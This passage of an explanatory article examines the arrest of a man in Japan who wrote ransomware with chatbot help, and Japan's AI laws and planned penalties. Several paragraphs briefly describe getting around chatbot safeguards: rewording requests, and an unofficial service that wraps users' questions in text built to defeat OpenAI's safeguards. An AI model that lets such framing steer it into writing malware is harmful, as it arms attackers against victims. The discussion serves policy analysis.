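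A law deters people partly through the risk of getting caught, and in this case that risk was small. Without the SIM-card fraud, the police might have learned of the program only when a victim complained, or never. The National Police Agency wrote that attackers who exploit the anonymity of the internet run a relatively low risk of exposure.

But this is a problem of detection, which a differently worded offence would not have solved. Even if parliament had made it a special crime to write malware with AI, the police would have needed the same luck to find Hayashi. The existing offence also allowed them to act before anyone lost a file.

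Finding him earlier would have required someone to notice what he was asking the chatbots, and the chatbots' operators were best placed to do that.

### Friday's call for regulation

In its report on the arrest, the magazine Friday's online edition, FRIDAY DIGITAL, wrote that Europe and the United States were moving ahead with measures such as AI regulation laws, while Japan was not yet ready and probably needed to respond immediately. It did not attribute this opinion to any lawyer or official or explain what new rules should require.

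CyberInsider also put the arrest in the context of regulation, noting that the European Union had passed its AI Act on 21 May 2024 and that Japan's AI strategy council had met the next day. The council could not have been responding to the case, because the police did not re-arrest Hayashi until five days later.

The contrast with Europe and the United States was weaker than Friday suggested. The American measures listed in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) include voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Google and other companies made in July 2023. Neither those commitments nor the European law existed when Hayashi wrote his code.

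It is unclear whether later foreign rules would have covered his tools either. 日本時事新聞 describes a comparison of such rules that officials prepared for the Cabinet Office working group. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million. California and some other American states set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, with civil penalties of up to $1 million. These rules target developers of the largest models. If Friday was right that Hayashi used a "wild" AI by an unknown author, regulators would first have had to find that person.

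Japan's policy on AI risks was voluntary at the time. In April 2024, a month before the re-arrest, two ministries issued guidelines for businesses that listed the use of AI for fraud among the risks, but added that such risks "should not immediately hinder" companies from developing or using AI. People who sell chatbots to criminals have no reason to follow voluntary guidelines. The same white paper reported that criminal chatbots such as BadGPT and FraudGPT had begun to appear a few months after ChatGPT's release, about when Hayashi was at work.

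### The AI promotion law of 2025

Parliament approved Japan's first law specifically on AI on 28 May 2025, a year and a day after the re-arrest. The law took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes it as an "innovation-first" blueprint. The law's text supports that description, since most of its provisions concern research, shared computing facilities, education and a national plan for AI.

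Article 3 of the law, which sets out its basic principles, recognizes that AI developed or used "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods" could facilitate crime, and calls for transparency and other necessary measures (official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which wrongful use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and then to give companies and others guidance, advice and information.

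Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. But the law contains no penalties, so a company that refuses faces no fine or other punishment under it. The law also does not mention foreign companies, which run many of the chatbots that people in Japan use. According to the legal guide Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, discussions in parliament made clear that lawmakers expected the law to apply to these companies.

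If this law had been in force in March 2023, it would almost certainly not have stopped Hayashi or helped the police to catch him. It creates no offence for users and does not require a chatbot to refuse anything. Officials could have studied his case after the arrest and advised companies on it, but not an operator they could not identify. Even the power to study cases fits his poorly, because nobody had used his ransomware. A member of the working group pointed out in October 2026 that Article 16 assumes somebody's rights have already been infringed, and questioned whether the government could ask for reports when there was only a risk of infringement.

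In December 2025, the government supplemented the law with guidelines and a basic plan for AI. The National Police Agency wrote that the plan covers the use of AI in police work and the response to crimes that misuse AI. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, citing Jiji, reported that a draft revision of the plan in June 2026 called for closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers against misuse, and highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI.

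### Safeguards and official advice

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in February 2024, puts much of the responsibility on companies. Its *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hayashi's arrest as an example of AI misuse in cyberattacks and describes AI providers as bearing "direct responsibility for preventing exploitation", because they control what their services produce, set the terms of use and moderate content. Developers, who design and train the models, are also finding it harder to avoid responsibility for misuse they did not intend.

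For the same report, researchers interviewed two unnamed security companies. One wanted companies, universities and the government to share the questions that criminals put to AI and the types of model they use, much as security companies already share the internet addresses that attackers use. It also wanted Japan to consider legal measures. These were the company's views, not the institute's recommendations. If Hayashi got his code by rewording his requests, such sharing might have helped against him, but only if a provider had first recognised the trick and warned others.

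In an August 2024 interview with Trend Micro, Professor Uehara of Ritsumeikan University, who researches digital forensics, said that services backed by large cloud systems, such as those of Microsoft and OpenAI, identify and reject malicious requests. He still expected misuse to become easy as less restricted services spread, including ones that run on a user's own computer. When a service runs that way, no company sees the questions or can close the account. The interviewer brought up the recent arrest, but Uehara was speaking about AI generally.

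A major provider can sometimes prevent misuse of its model through an unofficial service. Trend Micro's interviewer described one such service, BlackhatGPT, which passes its users' questions to OpenAI's model together with text designed to defeat the safeguards. If Hayashi's "unofficial version of ChatGPT" worked like that, OpenAI could have stopped him with better safeguards or by cutting off the service. OpenAI could not have stopped him if the service ran an unrelated model under the ChatGPT name.

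Tighter safeguards can also hinder legitimate security work, which often involves the same requests as an attack. In the Mexican case that Sasaki discusses, the attacker reportedly posed as someone testing security for weaknesses. A chatbot that refused everyone who said this would also refuse real testers. Uehara's own laboratory is studying how to automate such tests. A court can examine evidence of a defendant's intent, but a chatbot has to respond immediately, based mostly on what the user types. Yoshikawa's condition that safeguards should not make the tools worse for ordinary users is therefore hard to meet.

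The National Police Agency aims its practical advice mainly at potential victims, telling organisations to update their software, manage passwords properly, keep backups disconnected from the network and plan how to continue working during an attack. Only about 18% of the ransomware victims it surveyed for 2025 had such a plan. The recommended measures work equally well whether or not the attacker used AI. They would not have stopped Hayashi from writing the program, but a company with a disconnected backup could have restored its files without paying him.

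Parliament has also given the police the power, from October 2026, to break into and disable computers to prevent serious harm from cyberattacks. That could help against an attack in progress, but it would have been of little use against source code that sat unused, and unknown to the police, on a computer in Kawasaki.

### The 2026 plan for penalties

By late 2026 the government had concluded that advice to AI companies was not enough. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the working group's first meeting in October that a debate about simply tightening or loosening regulation could no longer deal with the situation. According to the group's outline of 18 November, some companies, which were not named, had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16.

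According to 日本時事新聞, the outline would oblige providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could recommend further measures and, if necessary, order them. A company would face punishment for defying the government's demands, but not directly for poor safeguards. The group limited the new duties to grave risks such as cyberattacks and terrorism, and left other risks to existing laws and guidelines.

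AI companies disagreed about how far the rules should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a product. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, warned that rules that did not cover foreign services would put the burden on companies in Japan.

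On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill along these lines. It would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The government still had to finish the bill and submit it to parliament, so for now the 2025 law has no penalties.

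These rules would probably not have stopped Hayashi either. They would apply only to AI above a capability threshold the government has not yet set, and only to services with a certain amount of use in Japan. An obscure chatbot could fall below both thresholds. The duty to report serious harm would not have exposed him, because he is not known to have caused any. If he had used a major company's model, the company would have had to maintain safeguards, but he may already have got around some in 2023. The power to demand reports might at least have helped the authorities find out what a known provider's chatbot had given him.

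His case alone is not a fair test of the bill, though. The working group was concerned with harm on a scale not seen before, and an AI agent that can break into networks by itself is much more dangerous than a chatbot that helps a beginner write a program. If only a few companies can build the most capable agents, rules for those companies could prevent much of that harm. The rules would do less if similar agents became available as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At their first meeting, members of the group raised the problem of open-weight models with unknown developers. A duty to take safety measures is difficult to enforce against a developer nobody can find, even if it is backed by orders and penalties.
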